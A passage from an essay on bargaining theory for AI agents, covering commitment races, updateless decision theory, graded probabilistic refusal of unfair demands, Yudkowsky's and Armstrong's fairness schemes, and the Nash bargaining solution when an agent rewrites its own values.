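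The worse conflict is, the surer she has to be. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin analyze a game of Chicken in which a driver loses 1 point for swerving and 10 for crashing. One driver can predict what the other, again called Alice, will do. Most predictors swerve if they foresee that Alice will drive straight, but some "crazy" ones drive straight whatever she does. Driving straight is Alice's best policy only if the predictor has less than a 1 in 10 chance of being crazy.

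That figure is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from conflict. The same division gives the threshold of 1 in 1,000 in the blackmail example. In the running example, if every Bob binds himself against conceders, Alice loses 3 by giving in and 5 in a conflict, both compared with the fair split, so she can tolerate a 60% chance that refusing won't help. If conflict between AI systems would be a catastrophe, the threshold would be tiny, and a small doubt about whether counterparts respond to her policy would make conceding better.

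In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni gives a reason to doubt updateless refusal. Alice refuses to let Bob's demand shape her policy because she doesn't want him to exploit her, but Bob may refuse to let her policy shape his demand for the same reason. She therefore can't be very confident that he will respond to her policy, and two updateless agents who meet may both hold firm.

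Alice may also have no idea what *r* is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes learning agents that evaluate whole policies, including in environments that react to the policy. Such an agent scores each policy by its lowest average reward across the environments the agent considers possible, and picks the policy with the highest score. If Alice thought that *r* could be as high as 0.7, she would score refusal at 1.5 and concede, because conceding always gets her at least 2. A cautious updateless agent might therefore give in to Bob.

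### Should she really refuse once Bob has committed?

Many people find it absurd to refuse when refusing can no longer help. Wolfgang Schwarz explains this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), his response to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain you will never face anything like this again. Schwarz says that of course you should pay. Being the kind of person who refuses might have prevented the threat, but you can't avoid it now that you have received it.

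Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that refusers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom we compare. Among people holding a blackmail letter, those who pay do better, but among people in general, known refusers may do better because they get fewer letters. Schwarz accepts that the second comparison is right for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but doesn't think it shows that refusing is rational for someone who has the letter. Schwarz also admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

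For AI agents, the engineer's question seems more important. Alice's developers choose her dispositions before she meets anyone, and whatever they think about rationality, they can prefer that she be disposed to refuse. They don't need a new decision theory for this. Schwarz notes that a vengeful causal reasoner, who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, also deters blackmail. Bob made himself rigid by changing what he wants, and Alice's developers could likewise change what she wants.

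Schwarz's more technical objection is that functional decision theory requires Alice to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, which is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If her function returns "refuse", supposing that it returns "accept" would therefore imply both that Bob bound himself and that he didn't. The theory needs some rule for deciding which consequences to keep, and Schwarz knows of no good one.

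Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. Their formula works only if someone supplies a map of what depends on the agent's decision function, and they call the lack of a method for finding such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Dai's proposal has the same gap, because it relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow forms beliefs about the consequences of each choice. Dai listed how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

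So no accepted formal theory yet derives, from a description of Alice and Bob, that her refusal would keep him flexible. The theories explain what she should do given *k* and *r*, but most of the disagreement is about those two numbers.

### Deciding too early

The source of Alice's expectations also matters. Critics of updatelessness argue that an agent has to choose between avoiding mistakes and being hard to exploit. If it lets what it learns influence its actions, it can avoid mistakes, but others can exploit it by controlling what it learns. If it decides in advance to ignore certain facts, it is harder to exploit, but it may be stuck with a policy it chose when it knew very little.

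In a commitment race, this gives agents a reason to settle their policies very early. An agent might worry that if it thinks carefully about Bob, it will conclude that he is going to demand 8 and that it should give in. To prevent this, it could commit to an aggressive policy after three seconds of thought. Arguments it meets later then can't help it, even though it hasn't refused to consider any particular one.

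The agent would still be open to exploitation if it learned everything first and then decided which facts to use. That decision would depend on everything it had learned, including Bob's demand, and Bob could foresee what the agent would decide.

Defenders of updatelessness reply to this objection that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. When such an agent learns something, it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. That response can't leave the agent worse off by the earlier self's standards, so the agent never has to stay ignorant.

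One of Dai's examples supports this. Someone draws balls one by one from an urn containing five red and five white balls, and before each draw an AI has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. The updateless algorithm never explicitly revises a probability, but the policy it picks is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. An ordinary learner would do the same, because the best policy in this case makes full use of each observation.

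Critics accept this correction but don't think it removes the difficulty. An updateless agent can learn anything, but it must decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on, using only its prior, the probabilities it assigned at the start. The urn case is easy because the balls don't react to the AI's policy. Bob does react, and whether Alice should let his demand influence her depends on how agents like him behave. If her prior is badly wrong about this, she may keep refusing long after the evidence shows that refusal doesn't work. Two agents with different priors may also settle on incompatible policies, even if each reasons correctly from its own prior.

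This seems to me only partly right as an objection to refusing Bob. A prior that contains little information about bargaining is a poor basis for demanding 8, but insisting on 5 risks much less, and the calculation above shows how wrong Alice has to be before she regrets it.

### Revising the prior without giving up the policy

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) opens with a case that makes a fixed prior look odd. An updateless agent pays Omega in a counterfactual mugging. The next week, Omega asks for money again based on the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so by the same calculation it should pay again.

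Open-minded updatelessness, the amendment that Demski defends, lets an agent revise its prior in some circumstances. Macé and colleagues developed it for agents that haven't thought of some possibilities. In their Chicken example, Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to hold her course and expects every predictor to give way. Then one drives straight at her, and the possibility occurs to her.

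If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new idea and keeps to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of crazy predictors at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior. She swerves if she thinks she should have given them a probability above 1 in 10.

This still differs from ordinary updating. She takes the predictor's move only as a reminder that crazy predictors exist, not as evidence that this one is crazy. If she thinks such predictors were always rare enough, she sticks to her policy.

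The amendment lets a sane predictor exploit Alice. If the predictor foresees that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve when she sees it drive straight, it will drive straight to make her swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness grows can't in general both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They describe a second version of open-mindedness, in which the agent revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't make it exploitable, but such an agent would crash into a predictor that really is crazy. They prefer the first version and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

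An originator of the idea, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, listed two ways a prior may change. The agent may become aware of new possibilities, or it may reflect on how it ought to set priors at all. The second gives Bob even more opportunity to manipulate Alice. He could bind himself and then offer her a clever argument that she should always have expected more agents like him. She would need some way to tell good arguments from ones he chose because they would make her give in.

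### Whether binding oneself would do just as well

An agent can refuse Bob without rejecting causal decision theory. DiGiovanni argues that if refusing is the best policy in advance, a causal reasoner that can bind itself will bind itself to refuse. The commitment has ordinary causal benefits, since Bob sees it and stays flexible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes a similar connection starting from updateless and functional decision theory, treating their recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self.

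Yudkowsky and Soares would say that binding oneself takes foresight and may use up resources, whereas their agent can act as if it had bound itself even when it never thought to. DiGiovanni answers that this depends on when Alice became such an agent. If she was already one before Bob made his decision, and he knew it, her disposition worked just like a commitment. If she becomes one only after he has bound himself, she needs a separate reason to believe that his earlier decision depended on the one she is making now. Admiring the same decision theory isn't enough, because they may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

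I think this leaves updatelessness with one real advantage, generality. Alice's developers can't write a contract for every tactic a future Bob might invent, but they could in principle build her to work out which policy would have been best against any of them.

Bob still has to believe that Alice is updateless. DiGiovanni doubts that he would, since agents do better in most situations by using everything they know, and an updateless Alice would have to override that habit just when doing so hurts her most. Training may also fail to produce the disposition. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, one common family of reinforcement learning methods can settle only on policies that match causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about dealing with a predictor. If Bob knows this, he may take Alice for a causal reasoner and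 bind himself. He could check a contract that forbids her to accept less than 5 much more easily than a disposition to reason from her prior.

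## Graded refusal: accepting unfair demands only some of the time

If Alice always refuses unfair demands, she gets nothing whenever this fails to deter Bob. But she can make his demand unprofitable by refusing only some of the time. If she randomly refuses a demand for 8 units 37.5% of the time, Bob's average payoff falls as much as it would in a population where 37.5% of responders always refuse, and she still gets her 2 units the other 62.5% of the time.

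Suppose Alice accepts a demand of *x* with probability *p*, and conflict costs Bob *c*. Her chance of refusing, 1 − *p*, takes the place of the share of refusers in the formula for flat refusal, so his demand fails to pay when

*p* < (5 + *c*) / (*x* + *c*)

If conflict costs him nothing, the limit is simply 5/*x*. Under graded refusal, Alice always accepts a share of 5 or more, and she accepts anything worse with a probability just under this limit. A cruder rule is to accept with a probability equal to the fraction she is offered, so that an offer of 2 out of 10 succeeds 20% of the time. The table compares the two:

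| Bob's demand | Limit if conflict costs him 0 | Alice's average at that limit | Limit if conflict costs him 2 | Cruder rule | Alice's average under the cruder rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 87.5% | 40% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 70% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 64% | 10% | 0.10 |

Flat refusal would give Alice 0 in every row, and conceding would give her 4, 2 and 1. Because Alice refuses more often as the demand grows, Bob can't make an unfair demand worthwhile by raising it, though he sometimes could against a fixed share of flat refusers.

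The cruder rule also deters Bob, but taken literally it makes Alice reject half of all fair offers, so she and Bob average 2.5 each when he offers an even split. She can fix this by always accepting offers of 5 or more, but she still gives up more than necessary whenever Bob makes an unfair demand.

At exactly 5/*x*, Bob would be indifferent between demanding *x* and asking for half, so Alice has to go slightly lower. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a 2016 page from a website of technical explanations, gives one way to do this. The ultimatum game is the standard laboratory version of Alice's problem, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other takes it or leaves both with nothing. In our notation, the suggested probability is

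*p* = (5/*x*)^1.01

Bob then averages about 4.99 from a demand for 6, 4.98 from a demand for 8 and 4.97 from a demand for 9.

Graded refusal is worth adopting in more situations than flat refusal because Alice loses less when it fails. Against a demand for 8, flat refusal beats conceding only if the chance that Bob learns Alice's policy in time is above 40%. For graded refusal, the threshold is 20%. An updateless Alice can also be less sure that counterparts respond to her policy. Graded refusal beats conceding if refusers face firm demands less than 80% as often as conceders do, while flat refusal requires less than 60%.

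However, these figures hold only if a graded refuser faces firm demands as rarely as a flat refuser would. The graded refuser may well face more of them, because Bob risks less by making them to her.

### Accepting a worse deal if the other side also does worse

Yudkowsky suggested the underlying principle in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating in every round gives each player a total of 12, compared with 8 if both always defect.

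Suppose the other player will cooperate in three rounds only if it may defect in the fourth while you keep cooperating. You would get 9 and it would get 14, which is better for you than getting 8. But if you would accept this deal, anyone who can read your code will offer you nothing better, so Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse.

Honest disagreement is harder to deal with. The other player may sincerely believe that (11, 13) is fair and that you are asking for too much. Agreeing to (11, 13) rewards self-serving ideas of fairness, but refusing any compromise leaves you both with 8. Yudkowsky's answer is to accept something like (10, 11). The other player then gets less than the 12 you consider fair, so it gains nothing by disagreeing with you, and you both still get more than 8.

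The general principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would at the fair point. Yudkowsky imagined each side preparing a list of such deals, for instance (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), where the first number is your own share. Both shares fall, but yours falls faster. The other side prepares a similar list starting from its own idea of fairness, and the two lists should meet unless one is badly skewed.

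You can't offer Bob a deal worth slightly less to him than the fair 5, because he has bound himself to turn down anything below 8. But you can accept his demand for 8 only some of the time, leaving him with nothing otherwise, so that he averages less than 5. A commenter on the 2013 post came close to this solution by proposing to accept (11, 13) with 80% probability. In that example each side gets 8 if you refuse, so the other side averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly the fair amount, and you average 10.4. The probability has to be slightly below 80% for the other side to do worse than it would by accepting the fair split.

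Yudkowsky later put the random version into a novel, where children learn it as a rule for dividing sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the lesson for a stake of 10 and stresses that refusing isn't meant as retaliation. An unfair offer may be an honest mistake, so the responder refuses only often enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making it.

Some waste seems hard to avoid in any scheme of this kind. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining method can always capture the whole gain while giving people no reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky wanted to waste as little as possible while ensuring that no one gained by lying.

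#### Armstrong's variant

In the discussion of the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a scheme that wastes less. Each side states the outcome it considers fair, and each then receives the share that the other side considers fair for it. If Alice thinks 5 and 5 is fair and Bob thinks 2 for her and 8 for him is fair, Alice gets 2, Bob gets 5, and 3 units go to waste. In Yudkowsky's example the result would be (11, 12), which is better for both players than (10, 11).

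Bob can't gain by exaggerating his own share, because his statement affects only what Alice gets. But for the same reason, he gains nothing by treating her well. He gets 5 whether he assigns her 5, 2 or nothing. Another commenter pointed out that some agents might break such ties by choosing whatever hurts the other side most, and called them "pirates" after a well-known puzzle in game theory. Even if Bob isn't a pirate, a slight grudge or a little noise could change how much Alice gets, and he could threaten to assign her nothing without losing anything himself.

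Yudkowsky's scheme avoids this by taking something from Bob for each unit he withholds from Alice. Even a tiny deduction gives a pirate a reason to be fair. Armstrong's scheme sets the deduction to zero, so choosing between the two means choosing how steeply to penalise disagreement. When agents can read each other's code and disagree honestly, there is a case for a deduction very close to zero. Armstrong's scheme can't be used with a Bob who has bound himself to accept nothing below 8, because it would give him 5.

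#### Nonexploited bargaining

Garrabrant and three colleagues formalized Yudkowsky's principle in a 2017 series of posts called *Cooperative Oracles*. Each player has a "fair set" of every outcome in which that player doesn't feel exploited. It may include outcomes in which the player exploits somebody else. The players choose from the outcomes in everyone's fair set, picking one that can't be improved for any player without making another worse off.

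The method would fail if the fair sets didn't overlap, so Garrabrant and colleagues restrict what a fair set can be. Whatever the others do, a player must have some response that leaves it unexploited by its own standard. If two responses qualify, any random mixture of them must also qualify. Roughly, the qualifying responses also can't change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one outcome lies in every fair set, and that the overlap contains a best outcome in the required sense.

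The examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. In *Cooperative Oracles*, their payoffs are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*. Suppose each player objects only to the other coming out ahead. The first player's fair set is then *p* ≤ *q* and the second's is *q* ≤ *p*, so the overlap is *p* = *q*. The best point in the overlap is full cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

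Now suppose each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other only 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other should fall a further 0.1 below 0.8. Writing *u* for the payoff that both receive at the best point in the overlap, we get

*u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*)

which gives *u* = 23/30, or about 0.77. Each player has lost almost a quarter of what full cooperation would have given it by holding out for a tenth more. That is still much better than mutual defection, which gives them both 0, though losses of this kind can become serious when two graded refusers disagree more widely about fairness.

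In a third example, the first player objects to being exploited, but the second considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates. The overlap then contains every outcome in which the second player cooperates, however little the first one does. The method doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur, so it doesn't protect a player who doesn't mind being exploited.

*Cooperative Oracles* says in its introduction that this approach is attractive because dividing the gains fairly no longer has to be a group endeavour. Alice can decide which outcomes she will tolerate without first agreeing on a formula with Bob. She still has to choose a fair point to measure from, and the method leaves that choice entirely to her.

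### From unfair offers to threats

The same calculation works for threats and commitments of other kinds. Let *X* be what Bob gets if Alice gives in, *F* what he would get from the fair outcome, and *D* what he gets if she refuses. She should give in with a probability just under

(*F* − *D*) / (*X* − *D*)

The formula for dividing 10 units is the case where *F* is 5 and *D* is −*c*.

In one game of Chicken, both drivers lose 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If neither has committed, they can toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2, and we can treat that as the fair outcome. Now suppose Bob commits to holding his course. He does better than the coin toss only if Alice swerves more than 102/105 of the time, or just over 97%. If she swerves exactly 97% of the time, he averages 1.85, less than the 2 he would have averaged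 from the coin toss.

Alice averages about −4 against this committed Bob. She would get −1 by always swerving, but that would encourage the tactic. If she never swerved, she would get −100. A crash is so bad for Bob that a 3% chance of one is enough to cancel his gain, so Alice can still swerve 97% of the time.

Alice can give in much less often when Bob would lose little by carrying out his threat. If Bob is a blackmailer who would get nothing without making a threat, *F* is 0 and the limit becomes *c*/(*X* + *c*). If he wants 8 and would lose 2 by carrying out the threat, Alice can give in at most 20% of the time. If he would lose nothing, she can't give in at all.

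If Bob would prefer to carry out his warning, refusing him doesn't deter anything. When a homeowner stops paying the mortgage, the bank repossesses the house to recover its money. It would have the same reason to do so even if no borrower had ever given in, so a homeowner who refuses to pay because he sees the bank's letter as blackmail will lose the house.

Defenders of the rule argue that Alice should apply it whether or not Bob can still change his mind, because if she accepted more readily once he had bound himself, he would have a reason to bind himself. In Arbital's example, with $10 at stake, a robot programmed to insist on $9 should get it at most 55% of the time. The page makes an exception for cases where nobody designed the other side's behavior. For example, a farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

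Graded refusal works the same way when Alice makes the offer. Suppose Bob has announced that he will reject any offer that gives him less than 8. Alice can offer him 8 with a probability just under 62.5% and otherwise offer him 5, which he will reject. The average payoffs are the same as when she responds to his demand.

### How large the penalty should be

On Arbital's curve, Bob loses only about 0.02 units on average by demanding 8 instead of asking for half. Against a flat refuser he would lose 5. The smaller penalty is enough to deter Bob if he knows Alice's curve exactly and cares only about his average share, but a slight taste for risk or a small benefit from being seen to stand firm could outweigh it. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* worried that publishing the odds would encourage overconfident opponents to make low offers and hope to get lucky.

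Responders who concede are a bigger problem. Suppose a fraction *d* of responders always give in, the rest accept with probability *p*, and Bob can't tell which kind he is facing. His demand then fails to pay only if

*p* < (5/*x* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

If 20% of responders always accept a demand for 8, the others can accept it only 53% of the time instead of 62.5%. If half always accept, the limit for the others falls to 25%. If 62.5% always accept, the limit is zero, and above that share the demand is worthwhile even if all the others refuse. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion of the 2013 proposal, saying that the penalty has to be steep enough that meeting an occasional responder who gives in doesn't make skewed demands worthwhile.

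Alice can buy a larger margin of safety by refusing more often. If she wants Bob to lose *m* units by making his demand, she accepts with probability (5 − *m*)/*x*, assuming again that conflict costs him nothing. The cost to her depends on how much he is asking for:

| Bob's demand | Alice accepts if Bob is to lose 1 unit | What the larger penalty costs Alice on average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 0.67 |
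| 8 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 44% | 0.11 |

Alice gives up little by using a large margin against extreme demands, because accepting them would get her very little. She gives up more by using one against a demand for 6, which is also more likely to come from someone who honestly disagrees about what is fair. So it would make sense for her to be lenient near the fair split and much stricter further from it.

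People seem to behave roughly like this, accepting offers less often as they become less fair. In one set of results that Arbital reports, responders accepted 96% of offers of $5 out of $10, 79% of offers of $4, 45% of offers of $3, 27% of offers of $2 and 20% of offers of $1. A proposer would therefore average $4.80 by offering $5 and $4.74 by offering $4, but only $3.15, about a third less, by offering $3.

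People who scored well on a test of careful reasoning accepted 92% of $4 offers. A proposer who knew this could average $5.52 by offering them $4, compared with $4.95 for an even split, so these responders accepted slightly too often to deter a small unfair demand.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni suspects that this rule, like updateless refusal, solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or counterparts reliably choose their best reply to it. Bob may have reasons to stay out of any such arrangement. If he stays out, a lenient curve at least gives Alice something most of the time.

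### What happens if Bob can ask again

The rule has a serious weakness when a refusal doesn't end the negotiation. Suppose Bob demands 9 and Alice accepts half the time, which is below the limit of 56%. When she refuses, he apologises and offers an even split, which she accepts because it is fair. Bob averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 and Alice averages 3, whereas they would have received 5 each if he had offered an even split at the start.

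Alice does even worse if she treats every offer as a new case. Bob can demand 9, then 8, 7 and 6, and finally ask for half. If Alice accepts each demand *x* with a probability just under 5/*x*, Bob averages about 8.3 and she averages about 1.7, which is less than the 2 she would get by accepting a demand for 8 immediately.

The general formula shows what has gone wrong. Alice calculated her odds as though Bob would get nothing after a refusal, but if an even split is always waiting for him, *D* is 5, the same as *F*, and the limit falls to zero. If he gets a second chance with probability *s*, *D* is 5*s*, and she can accept a demand for 9 with a probability of at most

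(5 − 5*s*) / (9 − 5*s*)

This is 38% if a second chance is as likely as not and 11% if it is 90% likely.

One suggested fix is for Alice to turn down every later offer that is worse than fair once she has refused the first. This prevents Bob from lowering his demand step by step from 9 to 6, but he can still fall back on an even split, so he averages 7. To stop that too, she has to walk away for good after an unlucky draw, even if he then offers her what she wanted.

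Alternatively, Alice could delay the draw. When she meets someone who tends to improve on a first offer, she can refuse that offer outright, explain her policy, and say that she will make only one draw and that no offers can follow it. Or she can haggle, turning down each unfair offer and asking for more than half herself, and make the random draw only after Bob has made his best offer.

All these fixes have a problem when Alice or Bob learns something new after the talks fail. Bob might try his next-best option and find it worse than he expected, or one of them might learn that the resource is worth more than they thought. A better offer from Bob would then be sincere, and if Alice has committed never to reopen talks, they both lose a deal they now want. But if she makes an exception for new information, Bob has a reason to claim he has some after every refusal. She often can't tell whether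 he has really learned something or is just making his second move.

Alice could also consider a second offer after refusing the first, but on worse terms for Bob. Suppose she accepts his first demand, for 9 units, only a quarter of the time. To keep his overall average below 5, she can then accept a second offer only if it leaves him less than about 3.7 units and gives her more than 6.3. This saves some deals that she would lose by walking away. However, it penalizes an honest Bob for having been wrong the first time, and he may be unable or unwilling to accept the smaller share.

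Bob's commitment makes this problem easier for Alice. If he is actually bound to take at least 8, he can't come back with an even split, so her refusal ends the bargaining. The exploit works only if Bob merely looks bound, or if his owner can send a second agent with softer terms. Alice should therefore refuse every unfair demand until she has checked that Bob can't return, and only then use the random draw. This gives Bob no new reason to bind himself, since he averages just under 5 when she uses the draw.

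### Knowing what Bob would lose

Alice also needs a fairly good idea of Bob's payoffs. In a clarification to the 2013 proposal, Yudkowsky warned that she has to count Bob's costs and other opportunities. Selling someone half as many paperclips as they wanted at an unfairly low price punishes them only if they can't buy the other half elsewhere on the same terms. If Bob can take his demand to another responder whenever Alice refuses, his payoff from refusal isn't 0, so she has to accept less often.

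Negotiators usually want to look as though they could easily live without a deal, but graded refusal gives Bob a reason to look as though conflict would hurt him badly. Alice then thinks a small chance of conflict is enough to deter him. If she believes he would lose 2 in a conflict, she may accept a demand for 8 almost 70% of the time. If he would actually lose nothing, he averages almost 5.6 and gains by making the demand.

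When she is unsure, she should therefore use the lowest cost *c* she considers plausible. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, defenders of the rule usually advise her not to give in at all, since any positive probability of accepting might be too high. Flat refusal has the advantage that she doesn't need to know *c*.

The formula also assumes that an 80% chance of 5 units is worth the same to Bob as 4 for certain. If 8 units would let him finish some project and 5 would be almost useless to him, he may accept a 62% chance of getting 8. Alice would have to measure the outcomes by how much Bob values them, and he has an incentive to mislead her about that.

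### Making the draw count

Finally, Bob has to believe that Alice will really let chance decide. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried the idea at work. Before a performance review, the employee told the boss that they would stay with the company with 100% probability after the best rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which meant staying.

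The boss never saw the die. The employee had offered to fix the result in advance cryptographically, but the boss didn't think this was necessary. The employee ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, where people were used to thinking in probabilities. A commenter warned that in most workplaces the same announcement would look like a nasty game and damage trust. Nor can anyone tell from one review whether the schedule affected the rating.

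AI agents could use a standard method for tossing a coin at a distance. Alice picks a secret random number and publishes its hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets others check the number later without revealing it now. Bob then sends his demand with a random number of his own. Alice reveals her number, and the two numbers combined determine whether she accepts. Because Bob can check her number against the hash, she can't change it after seeing his.

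Graded refusal works only if Bob cannot predict the draw. If Alice's code contained the seed for her random numbers and Bob could read it, he could run the code himself and demand 8 only when he knew she would accept. In this respect, complete transparency would make her easier to exploit.

But even a perfectly fair draw doesn't force Alice to follow the result, and Bob won't object if she accepts his demand when she was supposed to refuse. She therefore needs the same kind of binding as an agent that always refuses unfair demands. Her contract has to be slightly more complicated, because it must let her accept an unfair deal only when the draw permits it. A sandbox like the Airlock could enforce this by releasing her signature only if the revealed numbers result in acceptance, provided that she and Bob can't then make the same deal some other way.

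## Choosing which split to insist on

In every form of refusal so far, Alice compares Bob's demand with a fair split of 5 and 5. That split was easy to choose because nothing distinguished Alice from Bob. But once Bob has rewritten his values, he differs from her, and most standards of fairness depend on what each side wants. If Alice recalculates the fair split using his new values, she may conclude that his demand for 8 is fair and that she has nothing to refuse.

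### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known standard comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. It starts from each side's utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The numbers cover gambles too, so a 50% chance of something is worth half as much as having it for certain (counting nothing as 0). The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

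(*A* − *A*₀)(*B* − *B*₀)

Here *A* and *B* are the utilities that Alice and Bob get from the agreement, and *A*₀ and *B*₀ are what they get without one. In the running example, utility is the number of units, and *A*₀ and *B*₀ are both 0. An even split gives a product of 25, while a split of 2 and 8 gives 16.

Nash proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. It never picks an agreement if another would be better for both sides. It treats two sides in identical positions the same way. Removing options it didn't pick doesn't change its choice. And its choice doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities. If Bob doubles all his numbers, he still has the same preferences, and every product doubles, so the same split still has the largest product.

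Bob can still move the solution by changing the disagreement outcome. When both sides value units in the ordinary way, his share is

5 + (*B*₀ − *A*₀)/2

If he could get 6 units elsewhere, the formula gives him 8. It also gives him 8 if he can make Alice lose 6 units in a conflict while losing nothing himself, or if he rewrites himself to enjoy conflict as much as he would enjoy 6 units. The formula treats all three cases alike, though many people would call the outside offer a fair reason to ask for more and the other two extortion.

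He can also move it by changing how he values shares of the stake. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating the tariff it will charge on imports from the Union. The rate can be anything from 0 to 1, and the country prefers a higher rate. If both sides' utilities are linear in the rate, the Nash solution is ½. If the country becomes risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the rate, the solution falls to ⅓.

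Negotiators therefore have a reason to hide their aversion to risk. Kıbrıs cites a 1979 result by Crawford and Varian that each side does best by claiming the least risk-averse values it can, and that when they are dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares. Unlike a person, who would have to lie, an agent that can rewrite itself can make the claim true. It can even give itself a preference for risk.

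### When Bob wants all or nothing

Suppose Bob now cares only about whether he gets at least *t* units, where *t* is 5 or more. Getting *t* or more is worth 1 to him, and getting less is worth 0, the same as conflict. Alice still values every unit equally.

If they can only agree on definite splits, any split that gives Bob less than *t* makes the product zero. Giving him more than *t* makes Alice worse off without making him better off. The Nash solution therefore gives him exactly *t*, so Bob can choose his own share by choosing what to want.

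But Nash didn't limit agreements to definite splits. He noted that a fair bargain might use "a probability method to decide who is to gain in the end". Suppose Bob gets *t* units with probability *p*. The rest of the time Alice gets all 10, since a smaller share is worthless to him anyway. She then averages 10 − *pt*, and the product is

*p*(10 − *pt*)

This is largest when *p* is 5/*t*. Bob then averages 5 units, and so does Alice:

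| Bob's threshold *t* | Nash split without lotteries (Alice, Bob) | Bob's chance of getting *t* with a lottery | Average units with a lottery (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 5 | 100% | 5, 5 |
| 6 | 4, 6 | 83% | 5, 5 |
| 8 | 2, 8 | 62.5% | 5, 5 |
| 9 | 1, 9 | 56% | 5, 5 |

Raising *t* only lowers Bob's chance of getting it. If he disliked risk before the change, his former self would count this as a loss.

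The chances in the table are the same as the limits for graded refusal, because both methods hold Bob's average to 5. But when Bob loses the lottery, Alice gets the whole stake, whereas a refusal would lead to conflict. Against a demand for 8, she therefore averages 5 with the lottery, compared with 1.25 under graded refusal.

More generally, Nash's proof implies that his solution always gives each side at least half of the most it could gain from any agreement the other would accept. Nash showed that if the utilities are rescaled so that the solution gives each side a gain of 1, no available agreement gives them a combined gain of more than 2. Neither side would accept an agreement that was worse for it than conflict, so neither can gain more than 2. Alice's best possible gain is 10 units, provided Bob would accept getting nothing as readily as conflict. She then averages at least 5 units,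 whatever else he does to his values.

This suggests that Bob's tactic works because the split has to be certain. An agent that wants all or nothing can still accept an equal chance of getting everything, and Fearon listed drawing lots as one remedy for stakes that are hard to divide.

### Where the lottery fails

Bob can prevent this by also binding himself to reject lotteries. That leaves only definite splits, and the Nash solution again gives him 8.

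He can get a similar result by learning to hate losing the draw. In the first section, Bob ranked every deal worth less than 8 slightly below no deal, which raises his chance of getting 8 to slightly above 62.5%. If losing the draw is as far below conflict for him as winning is above it, the Nash solution gives him 8 with probability 87.5%. If losing is three times as far below, he gets 8 for certain. Alice's guarantee doesn't help here, because Bob now prefers conflict to letting her have everything.

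The draw may also be impossible to enforce. If Bob loses, he gets nothing he values from honouring the result, so he has no reason not to go back to demanding 8. Alice would still prefer 2 units to a fight if she lost. The two agents would have to hand over the stake beforehand to something that automatically divides it according to the result, since a cryptographic coin toss doesn't solve this problem.

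Even with a fair and enforceable draw, Bob can gain by changing his values if Alice dislikes risk. Suppose her utility is the square root of her share. Before Bob changes his values, the Nash solution gives her 3.33 units and him 6.67. If he then decides that he wants 8 or nothing, the Nash solution gives him 8 about 90% of the time, so he averages 7.2. Alice gets a gamble that is worth the same to her as 2.5 units for certain. This is still half of her best possible utility, but only because she dislikes risk so much that 2.5 units give her half the utility of 10.

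### Scoring Bob by his earlier values

Alice could instead work out the fair split from the values Bob had before he changed them. That split is 5 and 5, even if he has since learned to enjoy conflict, hate losing or reject lotteries.

The present Bob won't accept 5, so Alice has to find something that he will accept now but that his former self would have valued at no more than 5 units. If he allows lotteries, a 62.5% chance of 8 meets both conditions, and she averages 5. If he doesn't, she can use graded refusal, which leaves her with about 1.25. Rejecting lotteries therefore makes her 3.75 units worse off and gains Bob nothing, so he has no reason to do it if he knows she will respond this way.

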